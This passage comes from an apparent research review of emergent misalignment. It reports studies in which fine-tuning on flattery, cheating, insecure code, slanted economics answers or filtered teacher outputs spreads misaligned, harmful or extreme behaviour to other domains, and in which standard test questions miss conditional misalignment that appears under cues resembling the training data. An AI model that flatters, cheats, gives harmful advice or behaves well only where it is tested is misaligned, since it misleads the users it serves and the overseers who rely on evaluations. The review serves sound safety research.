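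They tested this by changing how a model behaved in one context before training a new behaviour there. First they trained the model so that, when instructed to be playful, it answered web texts as it would with no instruction. Then they trained it to flatter in the playful context. The first step reduced the flattery's narrowness from 26.0 points to 5.6. For cheating, narrowness fell from 18.5 points to about zero, but for goblins it fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. They could also keep a behaviour from changing. A penalty that kept the model close to a reference persona cut cheating after reinforcement learning (training by reward) from between 42% and 55% to at most 0.2% in every context they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy.

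In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advising, tutoring, criticising and summarising), and trained a model on harmful answers from one of the twelve combinations at a time. Misalignment spread more strongly to requests with the same task than to requests on the same topic. A model trained to give harmful medical tutoring was thus more likely to give harmful tutoring about finance than harmful summaries about medicine. Misalignment also spread strongly between advising and tutoring, perhaps because both tell the user directly what to do.

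Requests also differ in how much room they leave for a harmful answer. An open question about a risky investment leaves much more room than a request to summarise a page of mathematics. A misaligned model would therefore look safe on a test made up of closed questions.

For more control, Askin and colleagues built an artificial language in which each task has two coherent answers, and called one of them "misaligned". Misalignment spread further across topics when the model had learned the task well. On the hardest task, the spread to other topics also rose from about 7% to 15% as the share of "misaligned" answers in the original training data rose from 32.5% to 100%. On the easiest task, it stayed between 15% and 18%. Earlier training can therefore change how far later training generalises, as the Bayesian explanation would predict for a prior, though the effect varies by task.

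Fine-tuning on harmless examples can still make a model misaligned. Askin and colleagues had a misaligned "teacher" model answer ordinary questions, filtered out anything harmful, and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. Both models started from the same weights. In one set of experiments with an open model, the teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time, the students 57.6%, and the original model 6.7%. When the teacher answered mathematics problems instead, the students gave misaligned answers 25.6% of the time. A person who inspected the examples would see only a rule like "answer the question well".

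### Economics lessons and political opinions

A careful developer might notice that the bird names are odd or that the insecure code is harmful. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) asked whether defensible data could have the same effect. They wrote two sets of answers to 200 economics questions, one right-leaning and one left-leaning, in dry academic prose, and checked that no answer strayed from economics.

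GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on these answers shifted in the same political direction on subjects such as criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. The shifts averaged 0.19 to the right and 0.17 to the left, on a scale applied by another language model. Answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. Some effects look like word association, since the right-trained models also preferred turning right at a fork in the road. Training on material that a company might really use also shifted the models. Fifty examples of workplace advice that explained individual problems in structural terms produced a leftward shift 90% as large as the left-leaning economics answers did.

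Graham and colleagues also trained a model on balanced answers, and it moved to the right of the original. A developer who wants to keep a model's political leaning unchanged can't assume that balanced examples will do that, because the examples shift the model from wherever it started.

On eight open questions about social groups, the judge found extreme content in 28% of the right-leaning economics model's answers and in none of the original model's. Part of this change may be a general loss of caution rather than ideology, because the right-leaning model also became more extreme on prompts designed to draw out hard-left views. Its extremity score on those prompts rose from the original's 0.11 to 0.31, slightly more than the rise from 0.09 to 0.28 on hard-right prompts. The shifts were smaller on an established set of opinion-survey questions, where a partisan score that started at 0.05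 moved only to 0.01 after right-leaning training and 0.07 after left-leaning training. An open model, Gemma-3, also shifted less than GPT-4.1.

Putting some of the examples in a prompt takes less compute than fine-tuning and can show which broad rule they suggest. Graham and colleagues gave the original model five of the examples and found that its answers on other subjects tended to move in the same direction as the fine-tuned model's, but by much less. The comparison is uneven because the fine-tuned model saw 200 examples four times each. Prompting can also miss a shift entirely. When they put examples of insecure code in a prompt, the model showed no broad misalignment, although fine-tuning on the same data produces it.

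### A straight line, and what it predicts

Betley, Cocola and colleagues write that narrow training can produce strange behaviours that are hard to predict from the data, and they doubt that a general predictive theory will be easy to find. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regularity that seems to conflict with this view. They fine-tuned five open models on unsafe advice or flattery in one domain, using many different training settings. They then compared how often each model showed the behaviour in that domain and in another.

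They plotted the rates on the bell-curve scale that Baek and colleagues used for agreement between classifiers, and the points fell close to a line:

rescaled rate elsewhere ≈ α + β × rescaled rate in the training domain

The line had an R² of 0.97 for models trained on unsafe medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice. The fits for all 14 pairs of domains in the main comparison had an R² of at least 0.9, and each pair had its own α and β. Different model families mostly shared a line, and changing the learning rate, training length or weight decay mostly moved a model along it. Changing these settings therefore reduced the spread of unsafe advice mainly by making the model learn less of it.

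Training only part of the network did change the slope. In the medical example, β was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the bottom three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the top three. Suppose a model gives unsafe do-it-yourself advice 10% of the time, and further training raises its rate of unsafe medical advice from 50% to 84%, which is one unit on the rescaled axis. The do-it-yourself rate would rise to 26% with the steeper slope and to 18% with the shallower one. Flattery, by contrast, was about as common elsewhere as in the training domain, whichever layers the researchers trained.

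The figure of 0.97 measures how well a line fits the points the researchers used to draw it. When they drew the line from four models and predicted the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for flattery but 0.67 for unsafe advice, which leaves a third of the variation unexplained. One model trained on unsafe advice about extreme sports had a slope of 0.16 for medical advice, while the other slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

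The line and the claim of unpredictability are also about different things. The line estimates how much of a known behaviour will appear in a chosen domain, once somebody has measured other fine-tuned models on both. To draw one for the bird names, a researcher would first have to think of asking about the number of American states. The other predictors also depend on knowing what behaviour to look for. Zhang and colleagues could use the model's activity on questions before fine-tuning to predict which of them would receive misaligned answers, and Zhao and colleagues could partly predict how far goblins would spread. The amount of a suspected side effect is fairly predictable in the cases tested so far. Nobody has shown how to list the side effects of a new data set in advance, although a prompt containing some of its examples may suggest a few.

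Mukherjee and colleagues varied the amount of data and the training settings, but did not mix the bad examples with good ones. Real training data are usually mixed, and mixing can make a model behave differently in its training domain than elsewhere.

### Clean on the standard questions

Dubiński and colleagues examined three methods that other researchers had reported to prevent emergent misalignment. One is to mix the bad examples with harmless ones. Another is to train on the bad examples first and on harmless conversations afterwards. The third, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to every bad example that asks for the behaviour or excuses it, so that the model can fit the examples without behaving worse in general.

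All three worked on the usual eight questions. The researchers then rewrote the questions, or added an instruction to them, to make them resemble the training data. For the models trained on insecure code, they asked for ordinary answers in a format that looked like code.

| Model and training | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, questions resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|
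| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, the rest harmless chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |

The last row shows the control with a stated purpose, which had looked harmless in the original experiments. GPT-4o trained on the same data showed almost no effect in either column. The answers also included extreme opinions and harmful advice on subjects unrelated to code. Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment*.

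The mixtures show most clearly why the standard questions missed it. They contain two kinds of request, ordinary chat with helpful answers and programming with insecure ones, and they leave other combinations uncovered:

| Rule | Ordinary question (in the harmless chats) | Programming request (in the insecure code) | Ordinary question in a code-like format (uncovered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | helpful | insecure code | helpful |
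| Malicious wherever the prompt looks like code | helpful | insecure code | malicious |
| Malicious everywhere | malicious | insecure code | malicious |

The harmless chats rule out "malicious everywhere", but the other two rules still fit every example. They also agree on the standard questions, which resemble the harmless chats, just as "animal" and "background" agree on a cow in a field. They disagree on an ordinary question asked in a code-like format, as "animal" and "background" do on a cow on sand. Adding more ordinary chat would not separate the two rules, because they agree on those examples too, just as "animal" and "background" would agree on ten thousand more cows on grass.

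An inoculating instruction is ambiguous in the same way as the red pixel. It appears in the same words in every bad example, so the data don't determine what a model should do when a prompt contains only part of it or something similar. Dubiński and colleagues added such an instruction to the examples based on Hitler's biography. Nine of the ten models almost never claimed to be Hitler when the prompt had no instruction. These nine did so nearly 100% of the time with the training instruction, and fairly often with instructions that shared a few of its words, including one with the opposite meaning. With one harmless instruction that shared some words, some of the nine never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. The models differed only in their random seeds, and their rates without an instruction were nearly the same. McCoy and colleagues found the same pattern in their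 copies of BERT.

The interventions still helped. GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on standard questions and 65% on questions that resembled the training data, and mixing lowered both figures. Inoculation left less misalignment behind when a model trained on its own answers instead of another model's, or when the training answers included reasoning. In one experiment on deliberately wrong trivia answers, reasoning cut the rate under the training instruction from 18.4% to 3.1%. A different inoculating instruction for the Hitler data suppressed the persona in every run unless the prompt nearly repeated that instruction. Dubiński and colleagues also note that Anthropic, which uses inoculation in training its Claude models, measured a 75–90% reduction in misalignment. Anthropic used reinforcement learning and tested without the training instruction,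 whereas Dubiński and colleagues ran only small supervised experiments.

A developer who has the training data can rewrite test questions to resemble each part of it. Someone who has only the finished model would have to guess which cues matter. Dubiński and colleagues consider an exhaustive search for these cues impractical, since even an instruction forbidding unexpected characters could bring one out.
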